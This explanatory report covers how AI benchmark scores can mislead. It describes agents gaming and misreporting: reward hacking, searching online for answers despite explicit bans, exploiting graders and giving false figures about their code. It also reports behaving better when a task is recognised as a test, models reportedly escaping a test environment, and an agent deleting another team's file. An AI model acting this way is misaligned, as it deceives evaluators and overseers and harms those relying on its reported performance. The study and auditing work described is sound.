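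FrontierCode addresses some of the problems that METR found. Cognition, the company that created it, had maintainers write the tasks for their own projects. Cognition's researchers reviewed every task and solved a random selection by hand to check that the tasks were fair. Grading combines hidden tests with a list of quality criteria. An AI model judges some of the criteria, such as whether the agent wrote adequate tests of its own. FrontierSWE has far larger tasks. In the version that Anthropic used in June, agents had 20 hours for each of 17 projects, such as speeding up a compiler, and received a graded score instead of a pass or fail.

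The new scores are harder to compare across companies. OpenAI reports 53.3 per cent for GPT-6 Astra on the main part of FrontierCode 1.1, while Anthropic lists the same model at 42.8 per cent on FrontierCode 2.0. In its own test, OpenAI also gave Astra extra instructions, asking for "clean, mergeable code" and no unnecessary test files. It says it did not tune these instructions for the benchmark and that they resemble those in Codex, its coding product. Customers who use the model without such instructions may get code that maintainers are less willing to accept.

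## What does a score mean when the model itself can cheat on the test?

Coding benchmarks such as FrontierCode let an agent run commands on a working computer, so the agent may find a way to pass that the test's designers did not intend. In most of the cases so far, developers gamed the tests by choosing what to train on or what to publish, but agents now also cheat without anyone asking them to.

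### How agents learn to cheat

Developers train agents partly by reinforcement learning. The model attempts a task many times, a grader scores each attempt, and training makes the behaviour in high-scoring attempts more likely. Suppose an honest approach passes 20 per cent of the time and a shortcut that fools the grader passes 90 per cent. The shortcut earns a reward 4.5 times as often, so training strengthens it unless somebody notices. Researchers call this reward hacking. It is a case of Goodhart's law in which the model is the adversary.

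Models that can use tools have more shortcuts available. NIST, the US government's standards agency, reports that the data company Scale AI caught models looking up benchmark answers online. When Scale AI blocked a website that hosted many of the benchmarks, the models' performance fell by about 15 per cent. Other researchers altered coding tasks so that no honest solution could pass, and some leading models cheated in most cases.

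In July 2026, two OpenAI models left a closed test environment and took a benchmark's answers from another company's systems, according to *OpenAI says its AI models secretly broke out* (Kahn and Forlini, 2026). *Do Androids Dream of Breaking the Game?* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026), a University of California, Berkeley audit of ten prominent agent benchmarks, found that most could give near-perfect scores to an agent that had solved no tasks.

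Looking up an answer is not obviously cheating if nobody has forbidden it, but NIST's definition of cheating depends on what the evaluator intended, whether or not the instructions ruled out the shortcut. A model may have had no reason to think searching was wrong, but its score still doesn't measure the skill the evaluator wanted to test. Comparing its score with those of other models is also unfair to the ones that did the task as intended.

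### Twenty-two models and 23 hacking puzzles

*Every Model Cheats* (2026), by Kouremetis, Dawson and colleagues at the security company Dreadnode, contains the most detailed count of such cheating. They used Cybench, a benchmark of puzzles from hacking competitions. An agent passes a puzzle by submitting a secret string called a flag, which it is supposed to find by exploiting a deliberate weakness, such as a badly designed cipher. The puzzles date from 2022 to 2024, and people have since published solutions to such puzzles online.

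The researchers gave 22 models the same 23 medium-difficulty puzzles and the same tools, including web search, with a limit of 30 minutes per puzzle. Each model attempted each puzzle once under three conditions:

1. The baseline instructions did not mention cheating.
2. The standard instruction told the agent to solve the puzzle legitimately, and not to search for the solution online or look for the flag in the test's own files.
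3. The severe instruction listed the forbidden actions, warned that the test was monitored, and threatened automatic failure.

This produced 22 × 23 × 3 = 1,518 runs. An AI judge read the record of every run, and a simpler program searched the records for suspicious commands and queries. The judge then reassessed the cases where their results differed, and a person settled any that remained unresolved. The researchers left out 23 runs because one model, Grok 4.20, had mostly stopped without doing anything under the standard instruction.

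| | Baseline | Standard | Severe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Runs | 506 | 483 | 506 |
| Passes | 210 (41.5%) | 204 (42.2%) | 185 (36.6%) |
| Passes without cheating | 132 (26.1%) | 174 (36.0%) | 174 (34.4%) |
| Share of passes that involved cheating | 37.1% | 14.7% | 5.9% |
| Share of runs with any attempt to cheat | 33.0% | 18.6% | 8.5% |

In the baseline condition, agents passed 41.5 per cent of the time but solved only 26.1 per cent of the puzzles honestly. Of the 210 passes, 78 (37.1 per cent) involved cheating. Every model except DeepSeek-R1 tried to cheat at least once.

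### What the instructions changed

The instructions greatly reduced cheating. Claude Opus 4.8 went from attempting to cheat on 65 per cent of the puzzles to none under the severe instruction. But eight models still passed at least one puzzle by cheating under that instruction, and in seven runs the agent mentioned the ban in its reasoning and then broke it.

Honest solutions became more common at the same time, which shows that GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.8 had often cheated on puzzles they could solve. Kouremetis and colleagues describe the 15-point gap as inflation caused by cheating, and calculate that GPT-5.4's baseline score was inflated fivefold because only 2 of its 10 passes were clean. With the standard instruction, however, GPT-5.4 solved 9 puzzles honestly. Claude Opus 4.8 went from 8 clean passes out of 19 to 20 out of 20.

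In the baseline condition, the honest solve rate therefore understates ability and the pass rate overstates it. The models could probably solve about 35 per cent of these puzzles honestly, the level they reached under both instructions. That would mean cheating inflated the pass rate by an average of 6 or 7 points instead of 15. Even 35 per cent may overstate their skill, since a model could recall a published solution from training instead of searching for it, and an audit of its actions would not detect that.

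The researchers also suggest that the instructions redirected some cheating. Runs with forbidden web searches fell from 161 to 25, while runs in which the agent looked for answers in the test's files rose from 15 to 20. An increase of five in 506 runs could easily be chance, although seven models tried this only after receiving the severe instruction. A blog summary by Kouremetis (2026), also titled *Every Model Cheats*, reports that the instructions backfired on four models. The full paper treats those increases in cheating as noise, because it estimates that two runs of the same model can differ by about four puzzles out of 23 by chance.

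### Why earlier audits found so little

A US government audit found cheating in about 0.3 per cent of Cybench logs. A later study, Meerkat, found it in 16 of 464 successful runs (3.4 per cent) in April 2026. Kouremetis and colleagues explain that they also counted failed attempts and searches of the test's own files. Their baseline did not warn against cheating, but other evaluators' default instructions may have.

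Different definitions of a forbidden search probably help explain the gap between 3.4 and 37.1 per cent. The Meerkat study counted cases in which an agent had demonstrably found a published solution. Kouremetis and colleagues counted any search that named the puzzle or its competition, even if it turned up nothing useful, so some of the 78 passes they classed as cheating may be honest solutions that followed a fruitless search. Failed attempts cannot explain the gap, because both figures cover successful runs only.

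The broader definition is better for studying how willing a model is to cheat. To estimate how many passes came from cheating, an auditor also needs to know whether the search helped.

### The newest models

In December 2026 the security company Gray Swan launched the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public tracker of AI models' behaviour, and news outlets concluded that the newest OpenAI and Anthropic models cheat far less than their rivals. For each of 20 models, the tracker gives the share of runs in which the agent cheated, averaged over 25 scenarios. Gray Swan keeps the test items private so that developers cannot train on them. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) adds that the scenarios cover 11 environments and that Gray Swan repeated each variant five times.

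| Model | Share of runs with cheating |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5 | 4.1% each |
| Gemini 4 models | 8.0% to 19.5% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 14.1% |
| Four models with downloadable weights | 16.6% to 44.1% |
| Grok 4.7 | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8% |

These rates have wide margins of error. For Claude Opus 5.5, Faisal gives a confidence interval of 1.2 to 7.8 per cent. So the exact order of the best models is uncertain, but the gap between them and Grok 4.7 or Gemini 3.8 Flash is too large to be due to chance.

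The figures can't be compared directly with Dreadnode's, because Gray Swan's scenarios resemble ordinary work and its definition of cheating is wider. In one case, an agent had to free up space in shared storage and deleted a large file that another team was using. Faisal also notes that Gray Swan funds its public tests itself but sells private evaluations to AI developers.

### Less cheating, or less detected cheating?

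A measured cheating rate is the true rate multiplied by the share of cheating that the auditor catches. Gray Swan recorded 8.0 per cent for Gemini 4 Neon, and Astra's measured rate was about a tenth of that. If Astra cheated as often as Neon, and the auditor caught all of Neon's cheating, then the auditor must have missed nine out of ten of Astra's cheats. That would be a very large difference in detection, so at least part of the gap between the two models' measured rates is probably real.

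Auditors still miss a lot of cheating. Efroni (2026) warns in *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* that human inspection and AI judges can both be unreliable. In the Dreadnode study, the AI judge overlooked cheating in records of more than 100 messages, so the researchers added the other checks. Meta's benchmark HackBench tests how well detectors find cheating in 169 records of AI agents doing research. The records contain 264 commands on average, and typically only one of them is a cheat, according to the Chinese news report *Meta AI 推出 HackBench 基准* (杨, 2026). The best detector, Claude Opus 5, scored 64.9 out of 100 on a measure that penalises both missed cheats and false accusations.

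HackBench is a hard test because the detector must name the exact command, which is harder than deciding whether a run contains any cheating. Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld (2025) found in *EvilGenie* that an AI judge was highly effective in unambiguous cases on programming problems. Detection is weakest in long runs where the cheating looks like normal work.

Newer models may also leave fewer clues. In its system card for GPT-6 Astra, the predecessor of GPT-6.2 Astra, OpenAI reports that the model took fewer harmful or unauthorised actions than GPT-5.6 Sol, but that auditing it requires more than reading its written reasoning. A commentary on that card, *gpt 6 astra the system card alignment and what comes next*, describes a model that misbehaves less often but hides it better.

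If a model behaves better when it recognises a test, its measured cheating rate can be accurate for the test but too low for ordinary use. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) examined this effect with a task designed to tempt agents into cheating. Claude Fable 5.2 cheated in 34 per cent of runs. When peralice added a line saying that the task was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour, the rate fell to 7 per cent. The same line barely affected the previous version, Fable 5.1, whose rate went from 57 to 53 per cent.

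This was a few days' work on one task, and peralice calls it very tentative. But other observations in the same post suggest the same thing. Fable 5.2 rarely cheated in most of the environments peralice's group had built to catch cheating, yet it exploited a flaw in an ordinary Terminal-Bench task. Peralice almost dismissed some of its detected cheating as grader errors because the model had given false figures when describing its code.

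Anthropic's audits suggest that its models have come to recognise tests more often. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that in 43 per cent of audit records for Claude Mythos 5.2, signs inside the model indicated that it was treating the situation as a test and that this had shaped a real choice. The figure was 36 per cent for Opus 5.5 and 32 per cent for Opus 5. Anthropic did not estimate how much this changed the model's behaviour, or in which direction.

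So some of Fable 5.2's improvement probably depends on recognising that it is being tested. These experiments cover only Anthropic's models and cannot explain OpenAI's lower figures. If a model stops cheating when it recognises a benchmark, its score measures its ability more accurately, but its low cheating rate is a weaker guide to how it will behave when a company uses it for real work.

That company may also run several agents together. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) ran 17 experiments with six leading models and found that agents that rarely cheated alone usually cheated after seeing a teammate do so. Among agents that saw a cheat accepted, 94 per cent cheated too. Even when an AI reviewer had rejected the teammate's cheat, 34 per cent still cheated. A low cheating rate for an agent working alone is therefore poor evidence of how agents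 will behave in a team.

### What a score report should contain

Developers have published little of the information needed to interpret such scores. Kouremetis and colleagues checked the reports of the seven developers whose models they tested. Four evaluate cybersecurity skills, but none of those four reported auditing the results for cheating. Anthropic excluded runs with cheating from Claude Opus 4.7's coding scores but did not apply the same check to the model's cybersecurity scores.

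A single score was not enough to compare two models in the Dreadnode study. Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 each passed 19 of the 23 puzzles in the baseline condition, but GPT-5.5 led 15 to 8 when only clean passes were counted. With the standard instruction, neither model had a cheated pass, and Opus 4.8 led 20 to 17, a difference small enough to be chance. A reader who saw only one of these results could conclude that the models were equal, that GPT-5.5 was much better, or that Opus 4.8 was slightly better.

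A useful report would give the overall pass rate, the share of runs that passed without cheating (the clean pass rate), and the share in which the agent tried to cheat and failed. If cheating is common, the evaluator should repeat the test with a clear rule against it, because the clean pass rate counts an agent as failing even if it cheated on a task it could have done honestly. The report should also include the instructions and list the agent's tools, because one paragraph added to the instructions cut the share of runs with cheating from 33.0 to 18.6 per cent.

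Readers also need the evaluator's definition of cheating and an estimate of how much cheating the audit misses. The evaluator can make that estimate by planting known cheats in some records and counting how many the auditor finds. For models that recognise tests, the report should compare how the model behaves when it is told the task is a test and when it isn't. It should also give the number of runs, since a cheating rate of 1 per cent is much stronger evidence after 10,000 runs than after 100.

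## Can a test be built that is hard to game?

Audits catch cheating only after it has happened. A test's designer can also try to make gaming harder from the start. The Ladder limits what competitors learn from their scores, and tune-before-test evens out their practice. Designers who want to keep the answers away from developers altogether have three main options:

| Design | What it prevents | What it costs | Whom one must trust |
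|---|---|---|---|
| Private questions under a published method | Training on the exact questions | Outsiders cannot look for errors in the questions | Whoever holds the questions |
| A contest with new tasks and a deadline | Training on the questions, and years of tuning against them | Results from different dates are hard to compare | The organiser |
| Questions that nobody can answer yet | Leaks of the answers | It suits few abilities, and some results take months | Whoever picks the questions and judges the results |

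### Private questions, public method

Truong, Wang and colleagues, in *Public AI Benchmarks Are Broken, But Are Private Benchmarks the Answer?*, divide a benchmark into content and design. The content is the questions, the answer key and the rules that turn answers into a score. The design is the account of what the benchmark should measure and the evidence that it measures this. They recommend hiding the content and publishing the design.

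The SAT, the American college entrance exam, already works this way. Its owner, the College Board, guards the questions but publishes detailed specifications and studies of how well scores predict university grades. Similarly, companies submit face recognition software to NIST, which tests it on images that it often keeps secret even after the test.

Hiding part of the scoring can also discourage developers from concentrating on one subject. Suppose a benchmark covers maths and coding, and a developer has ten units of effort, each worth one point in either subject. The organiser announces that one subject will count for 80 per cent of the total and the other for 20, but not which. A developer who puts everything into maths gets either 8 points or 2, while one who splits the effort evenly gets 5 for certain. If both outcomes are equally likely, the average is 5 either way, so a developer who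 dislikes risk will split the effort, but one who doesn't mind risk has no reason to. As Truong and colleagues report, the economists Ederer, Holden and Meyer showed that such a scheme can beat the best transparent one if the developer dislikes risk and knows its own strengths better than the organiser does.

The proposal is unclear about how much of the scoring to hide. Truong and colleagues count scoring rules as content, which should stay private, but they also list scoring methods among the things an organiser should publish. This matters because errors in a hidden grader can go unnoticed for a long time.

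Testing a commercial language model, unlike running the SAT, usually means sending the questions to the developer's servers, where the developer could keep them. The organiser must therefore keep replacing questions. Scale AI, which runs private leaderboards called SEAL, blocks models that may already have been exposed to the prompts. But Scale also sells training data to AI developers, and Truong and colleagues warn that this data may resemble its tests.

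### Who held the FrontierMath answers

FrontierMath, a set of very hard and mostly private maths problems, shows what can go wrong when an interested party holds the answers. Epoch AI announced the benchmark in November 2024, and a month later OpenAI used it to advertise its new model o3. Epoch disclosed only around then that OpenAI had funded the work. Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* later reported that OpenAI had commissioned 300 problems, owned them, and had access to the solutions. Epoch had needed OpenAI's permission to reveal its involvement, and many of the mathematicians who wrote the problems had not known about it.

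OpenAI had agreed only verbally not to train on the problems, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI quietly funded independent math benchmark before setting record with o3*. OpenAI has denied using them to guide o3's development. The denial may well be true, but readers of the o3 announcement could not check it.

When Epoch published its clarification, it was still preparing a holdout set of 50 problems whose solutions OpenAI would not receive. A set that small can reveal only a large gap between a model's scores on those 50 problems and on the other 250. If the model solves about 25 per cent of the problems, the gap has a standard error of 6.7 percentage points, so it would need to exceed about 13 points to be clear evidence that the model had seen the answers. OpenAI would also receive the holdout questions, and could in principle pay mathematicians to solve them.

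Branford and Kraft overstate the problem when they say such a deal "invalidates the very idea of AI evaluation". OpenAI could have the answers without using them, and Epoch remained free to test any model and publish the result. But Epoch needed OpenAI's written permission to share the problems with anyone else, so the secrecy kept the answers from OpenAI's competitors while OpenAI had them.

Secrecy also hid mistakes. In June 2026 Epoch released a new version of FrontierMath after finding errors in 42 per cent of the problems. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* lists 135 corrected problems and 12 removed ones. Only 12 of the remaining 338 are public, so outsiders had little chance of finding the errors. Digital Applied's *FrontierMath v2* (2026), a company blog post, reports that the corrections raised scores but left the rankings broadly the same.

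Public tests can be just as faulty, as SWE-bench Pro was. But OpenAI, which had not made that benchmark, could find the faults because the tasks were open to inspection.

### New tasks and a deadline

A competition can use questions before anyone has had time to leak them. Sculley, Cukierski and colleagues (2025) argue in *AI Competitions Provide the Gold Standard for Empirical Rigor in GenAI Evaluation* that AI researchers should rely on competitions far more than they do.

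Sculley and colleagues propose treating a test as leaked as soon as anyone posts it online or sends it to a model over the internet. They argue that older benchmarks estimated how well a model would handle more examples like those it had trained on, but people expect a generative model to handle tasks unlike anything it has seen. Only new tasks can test that, and a task stops being new once a developer has had a chance to learn from it.

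No fixed, published benchmark can satisfy this rule. Sculley and colleagues would choose a test that resists leaks over one that anyone can repeat, if researchers can't have both. They want a steady stream of contests in which hundreds or thousands of teams attempt the same task at once, so that it is equally new to all of them.

Kaggle can run entries on its own machines without a network connection, which keeps the hidden questions from getting out. Organisers have added other safeguards:

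- For the AI Mathematical Olympiad, an international team of mathematicians wrote new problems.
- The Konwinski Prize, a contest in fixing software, froze the entries for three months and then tested them on problems that users had reported in the meantime.
- In CAFA 5, 1,625 teams predicted the functions of proteins before laboratories had determined them. The organisers scored the entries months later, using newly published findings.

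Contests still leak information about the correct answers. In a contest on detecting signals from extraterrestrial life, the organisers had processed the files in order of their correct answers and left the timestamps in place, so competitors could work out the answers from the file dates. The artificial "alien" signals also had lower numerical precision than the real background noise, which left a small, detectable trace. In a contest on predicting earthquakes, a few teams found a research paper that described the test data. Sculley and colleagues report these cases themselves, and argue that large crowds of competitors uncover such flaws quickly.

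The term "gold standard" is nevertheless too strong. Kaggle's isolated machines can test only models that somebody hands over, and developers of leading commercial models rarely do that. An organiser who wants to include those models must send them the questions, so the test can be used for only one round.

Comparing results over time is also difficult. If the best entry solves 60 per cent of one year's problems and 75 per cent of the next year's, either AI has improved or the problems were easier. Sculley and colleagues accept that each result is specific to a point in time. An organiser could distinguish between the two explanations by running the previous year's winner on the new problems, if it still runs.

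Even the ranking within a single contest may be uncertain. Pavão's *How to judge a competition* points out that a cash prize can go to an entrant whose score is not significantly better than its rivals', citing a wheat-detection contest as an example. He adds that the ranking usually depends heavily on the choice of metric. Unlike a close comparison on a benchmark, which users can rerun, a close result in a contest with one-off tasks may never be retested.

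The position paper supports its case with examples from Kaggle but does not measure whether contests predict real performance better than benchmarks do. Its authors disclose that they worked at Kaggle. Google owns Kaggle and also develops its own models, so anyone who uses a Kaggle contest to compare those models with others has to trust that this ownership does not affect the results.

### Forecasting tournaments

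The organisers of CAFA 5 could not have leaked the final answers, because they didn't have them. Forecasting tournaments work the same way. Metaculus, a forecasting platform, runs a Cup with $5,000 in prizes and adds new topical questions each week. Metaculus also compares a team of ten professional forecasters with a team of the ten best AI bots on the same questions. This makes results easier to compare over time, since a hard set of questions affects both teams.

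In September 2026, Wilson (2026), in *Pros Beat Bots, but the Gap is Nearly Gone*, published the spring comparison. The summer results followed in December, in Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*. The professionals' lead had shrunk sharply since 2025:

| Season | Professionals' lead, in points per question |
|---|---|
| Third quarter of 2024 | 11.3 |
| Fourth quarter of 2024 | 8.9 |
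| First quarter of 2025 | 17.7 |
| Second quarter of 2025 | 20.0 |
| Spring 2026 | 1.3 |
| Summer 2026 | 0.3 |

The summer gap of 0.26 points had a p-value of 0.935, which implies a standard error of about 3.2 points. The professionals' true lead could be between roughly −6 and 6.5 points. That range excludes a lead as large as the one in mid-2025, but it is too wide to show which team is better. Four of the ten professionals individually beat every bot. A team of all 274 bots lost to the professionals by 12.08 points per question, so only the best bots have caught up.

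Other contests have had similar results. In *Tetlock Among the Machines*, de Neufville (2026), who works with an AI forecasting company, reported that a bot was leading the summer Metaculus Cup on 20 August and that bots held five of the top ten places. A year earlier, he had written that language models could not compete with the best human forecasters.

A high score on a leaked exam may reflect only memory. A bot can't have memorized the result of an election that hasn't happened yet, so a good record over many forecasting questions is evidence that it can draw conclusions from incomplete information.

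### Unsolved problems in mathematics

Mathematicians also have questions without known answers, and a computer can check some of the solutions immediately. In October 2026 an AI system refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a conjecture about how long computers need to solve certain logic problems, with a computer-checked proof. It cannot have copied the refutation from its training data, because nobody had found one. But one success does not show how many other problems AI systems have tried and failed to solve.

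When a test's problems are chosen in advance, the failures can be counted. Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) describes a benchmark of 68 unsolved problems posed by Paul Erdős, picked by the mathematician Thomas Bloom because he considered them important and difficult. A model has to prove or disprove each statement in Lean, a programming language for proofs, and a program then checks every step. Five models each had one attempt per problem, with a budget of $300 and 72 hours. GPT-6 Astra solved two of the problems, or 3 per cent, and the other four models solved none.

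Epoch then let Astra make further attempts, with larger budgets and different setups. Astra solved five problems across all attempts, at a total cost of more than $220,000. The official run cost about $20,000. The 3 per cent is therefore the result of one attempt at one budget. Epoch also published the failed attempts, which avoided the selective reporting that makes other scores hard to interpret.

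Failures on this test are harder to interpret than successes. A model may find the right idea but run out of money while translating it into Lean. When an OpenAI model settled another Erdős problem, on distances between points, its proof was 18 pages long, but the Lean version was 1.2 million lines. The problem statements may also contain mistakes. AI translated 18 of the 68 problems into Lean, and Epoch was still looking for experts to review them. If a translation is wrong, a valid proof may solve a different problem.

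Once someone publishes a solution to one of these unsolved problems, later models can learn it. Epoch therefore plans to compare models only on problems that were still open when the models' training data ended, which will leave fewer problems for each new comparison.

Epoch runs a separate collection, FrontierMath: Open Problems, in which a custom program checks each proposed solution. OpenAI is the only company that has bought access to these programs. Unlike its access to the original FrontierMath, this access does not include any answers, but OpenAI can check as many attempts as it likes.

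People still have to decide which solutions count. Epoch AI's *First AI solution on FrontierMath* announced that AI had solved a conjecture by Will Brian and Paul Larson. Epoch dropped the problem in July 2026 because it decided in hindsight that the problem was not notable enough. In August, Epoch credited humans with solving another problem, although one of them said that nobody could draw a sharp line between their reasoning and the AI's. In September, Epoch added a "human + AI" label for such cases, according to the change log in Epoch AI's *FrontierMath*.

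Tests of this kind need a question that is hard to answer and a reliable way to check the answer later. Epoch AI's *About FrontierMath* acknowledges that this requirement favours problems about constructing specific objects, mostly in combinatorics and number theory, and that AI may be unusually good at them. No future event or proof checker can settle whether a letter is tactful or a program will be easy to maintain. Unsolved problems are also too hard to distinguish between most models, as the four scores of zero show. Tests based on paid work are closer to what customers need, but their answers can leak.

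### An audit trail for every leaderboard

Most leaderboards will go on using ordinary questions, so readers need to know what is wrong with those questions. *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards* (Ganhotra, 2026) proposes the rule "no leaderboard without an audit trail". Each score would come with the results of a manual review, a list of requirements that the tests assume but the tasks leave out, and a description of the precautions against leaks and the remaining uncertainty. If part of the benchmark is cleaner than the rest, the developer would report a second score for that part.

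Ganhotra complains that OpenAI published its findings about both SWE-bench benchmarks but not its verdict on each task. Without those verdicts, others cannot recalculate old scores with the broken tasks removed. The rule would also cover companies' internal benchmarks. OpenAI reported that GPT-5.5 scored 73.1 per cent on its internal benchmark Expert-SWE, but did not disclose what was in it or how it was vetted.

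Parts of such an audit can be automated. *What the Specification Did Not Say* (Ding, 2026) describes a program that looks for tests requiring names or file locations that the task never mentions. In SWE-Milestone, a coding benchmark, 25 of 98 graded milestones contained such a test. Units of code with this problem failed in 80.6 per cent of runs, compared with 48.4 per cent for similar units without it. Removing the affected tests changed the models' scores but barely changed their ranking, so a buyer who saw both sets of scores would know to trust the ranking more than the percentages.

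Current practice is far from Ganhotra's standard. Ghaderi (2026), in *What Twelve LLM Agent Benchmark Papers Disclose About Themselves*, scored papers from 0 to 1 on how fully they described their tests. Eight papers on agent benchmarks averaged 0.38, and four on older kinds of benchmark averaged 0.66. None of the eight disclosed the cost of running the models. One person did all the scoring, so the figures are rough. Ghaderi does not claim that a well-documented result is trustworthy.

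Ganhotra's rule is still worth adopting, because it exposes faults that can't be seen from a score alone and is compatible with private questions. Epoch's change log for FrontierMath, for example, gives the number of problems it corrected and removed without revealing them. But a developer that writes its own audit trail could pick whichever "clean" subset gives its model the best score, so someone independent should choose the subset before seeing any scores. The trail should also cover the test runs, since a flawless set of questions would not have prevented the selective reporting on Chatbot Arena or the searches for published solutions on Cybench.

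## Why might competitors in an open contest end up trying the same ideas?

Even with fresh questions and an honest grader, a contest can waste most of its entrants' work if they all try the same idea. This is sometimes called groupthink. The psychologist Irving Janis made the term famous in *Victims of Groupthink* (1972), a study of foreign policy failures such as the American-backed Bay of Pigs invasion of Cuba. He described close-knit groups whose members want agreement so much that they stop weighing alternatives and keep their doubts to themselves. In a contest, the word is used more broadly to describe competitors converging on one approach because others use it or because it scores well, leaving alternatives untested.

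The pressure to agree that Janis described is the least likely cause, because strangers who want to beat each other have little reason to seek each other's approval. It could arise inside a team, but few competitors have one. In *Teamwork in Contests*, Lemus and Marshall (2023) studied 149 Kaggle contests and found that 92 per cent of entrants worked alone. Kaggle also requires people to submit something of their own before they join a team, and those who joined one had already made 16 submissions on average.

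Rational copying arises much more easily, because a competitor needs only to see a rival's method and its score. If her method scores 60 and the rival's scores 80, she has a good reason to switch, whatever anyone thinks of her.

Competitors can end up trying the same ideas without copying each other, because they all choose methods by the same score. Suppose ten teams start with ten different methods, never look at each other's work, and drop whatever scores badly. If one method scores much better than the rest, most of the teams will eventually find it and keep it. If the test is flawed, they may all end up with a method that exploits the flaw. Competitors may also start out alike because they took the same courses or use the same software.

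### What convergence costs, and what copying saves

Suppose ten teams each try a different approach, and each approach has an independent 10 per cent chance of success. The chance that all ten fail is 0.9¹⁰, or 35 per cent, so the chance that at least one succeeds is 65 per cent. If all ten teams use the same approach, and it either works for everyone or for no one, the chance of a success is 10 per cent. If the teams split evenly between two approaches, it is 19 per cent, and with five approaches it is 41 per cent.

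By the same calculation, an eleventh team would raise the chance of success by about 3.5 percentage points if it tried its own approach, but not at all if it copied another team's.

But this example assumes that a team picks an approach once, which then either works or fails. Most methods improve in steps, and copying lets teams start from a later step. If a standard method takes 80 hours to work out and one of ten teams publishes it, the other nine save 720 hours in total, which they can spend improving the method or trying something new. Copying also gives a working method to teams whose own ideas have failed.

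### Opening the code

Boudreau and Lakhani tested both sides of this trade-off on TopCoder, a platform for programming contests. As Boudreau and Lakhani (2015), in *"Open" disclosure of innovations, incentives and follow-on reuse*, describe, 733 members signed up for a two-week contest to write a program that annotates genetic sequences, a problem supplied by Harvard Medical School. A program scored each submission on speed and accuracy. The researchers divided the members into three groups of almost equal size and matched skill:

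- In the closed group, people could not see each other's code.
- In the open group, anyone could read every submission as soon as it came in.
- The third group was closed for the first week and open for the second.

Three experts then recorded which of ten basic techniques each submission used, and counted each distinct combination as an approach.

| | Closed | Closed, then open | Open |
|---|---|---|---|
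| People who submitted | 46 | 43 | 33 |
| Submissions | 319 | 236 | 99 |
| Distinct approaches | 27 | 25 | 19 |
| Median final score | 13 | 24 | 11 |
| Best final score | 71 | 83 | 100 |

The open group tried 30 per cent fewer approaches and achieved by far the best score. Its members reported working an average of 10.0 hours, compared with 14.1 in the closed group. Nearly all of its active members read other people's code, and those who did looked at an average of 34 submissions.

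The open group tried fewer approaches, but this is weak evidence of convergence because it also made fewer submissions. It tried a new approach about once in every five submissions, compared with once in twelve for the closed group. The concentration of submissions is stronger evidence. Boudreau and Lakhani used a standard measure of concentration, the sum of the squares of each approach's share of submissions. It was 0.149 for the open group and 0.099 for the closed group, equivalent to an even spread over 6.7 and 10.1 approaches. Having fewer submissions slightly raises this measure, but after correcting for that, the open group is still about 46 per cent more concentrated, if submissions are treated as independent. Every submission in the open group also used an approach from the more promising half, judged by the best score anyone achieved with each.

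So the competitors converged on a good approach to this problem. Boudreau and Lakhani caution that the higher score may not carry over to other problems. A group that copies its early leader could get stuck if the leader's approach has little room to improve and a better one takes longer to show results.

The experiment also had only one group under each rule, so one unusually talented or lucky person could have affected the best score. The third group's results fell between those of the other two on most measures, which makes a fluke less likely. The prizes differed too. In the open group, half the money went to people whose code the winners said they had used, so the lower effort there may partly reflect how the researchers paid people.

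Theorists disagree about whether sharing results ends the search too early. In *The Communication Structure of Epistemic Communities* (2007), the philosopher Kevin Zollman simulated scientists choosing between an established method and a new one that might be better. Each scientist used whichever method looked better so far and saw the results of colleagues they were connected to. When everyone saw everyone's results, the group settled sooner but was more often wrong. Unlucky results could lead everyone to abandon the new method, and then nobody produced the evidence that would have corrected the mistake. Rosenstock, Bruner and O'Connor later found, in *In Epistemic Networks, Is Less Really More?* (2017), that sharing results this widely makes groups less accurate only in a narrow range of difficult cases.

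In *Collaborative Learning in Networks* (2012), Mason and Watts ran 256 online experiments in which groups of 16 people searched for the best solution to a problem. Groups that shared information quickly did better than groups that shared it slowly, even though the researchers had chosen a type of problem that was supposed to favour slow sharing.

Zollman's mechanism depends on noisy results. An automatic grader gives the same program almost the same score every time, so competitors are less likely to drop a good method through bad luck. They may still drop a good method if its first, crude version scores badly.

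### Showing the scores without the code

All three groups on TopCoder could see each other's scores and ranks, so that experiment could not measure the effect of a leaderboard. When a leaderboard shows only scores, competitors can't see what to copy, but they can see how far behind they are, which may encourage some to try harder and others to give up.

Lemus and Marshall (2020), in *Dynamic Tournament Design*, modelled how people decide whether to make another submission, fitted the model to 57 Kaggle contests, and used it to estimate what would have happened without a leaderboard. On average, the contests would have had about 21 per cent fewer submissions and a best score 1.7 per cent lower. In about a fifth of them, however, the model predicted a better winning score with the leaderboard hidden.

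They then ran an experiment that did not depend on the model. They divided 220 students into 44 small contests, each with the same prediction problem and a $50 gift card for the winner, and showed a leaderboard in half of them. Contests with a leaderboard received about 39 submissions on average, and the others about 8. The best score was also higher with a leaderboard, by 30 per cent of the average best score.

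These results are good evidence that leaderboards increase effort, at least in contests like these, but much weaker evidence about the variety of ideas. Lemus and Marshall used the number of submissions as a stand-in for diversity and did not examine the methods. Extra submissions can be small adjustments to the same idea. On TopCoder, the closed group made more than three times as many submissions as the open one but tried only 1.4 times as many approaches.

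There are also theoretical reasons for hiding scores. *Public Leaderboard Feedback in Sampling Competition* (Hudja, Roberson and Rosokha, 2025) shows that in a contest with a fixed end date, a public leaderboard can reduce the expected number of attempts and lower the expected winning result. *Contests for Experimentation* (Halac, Kartik and Liu, 2015) considers problems that may have no solution. If the organiser announces every success, competitors take a long silence as a sign that the problem can't be solved, and may stop trying. Keeping successes secret prevents them from drawing that conclusion from silence. In the paper's model, secrecy alone does not help when the winner takes the whole prize, but combining it with a shared prize can make a solution more likely.

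### More rivals

Contest organisers often try to attract as many entrants as they can. In the example of the ten teams, this helps if new entrants bring new approaches. But each new entrant lowers everyone else's chance of winning, so people may put in less work.

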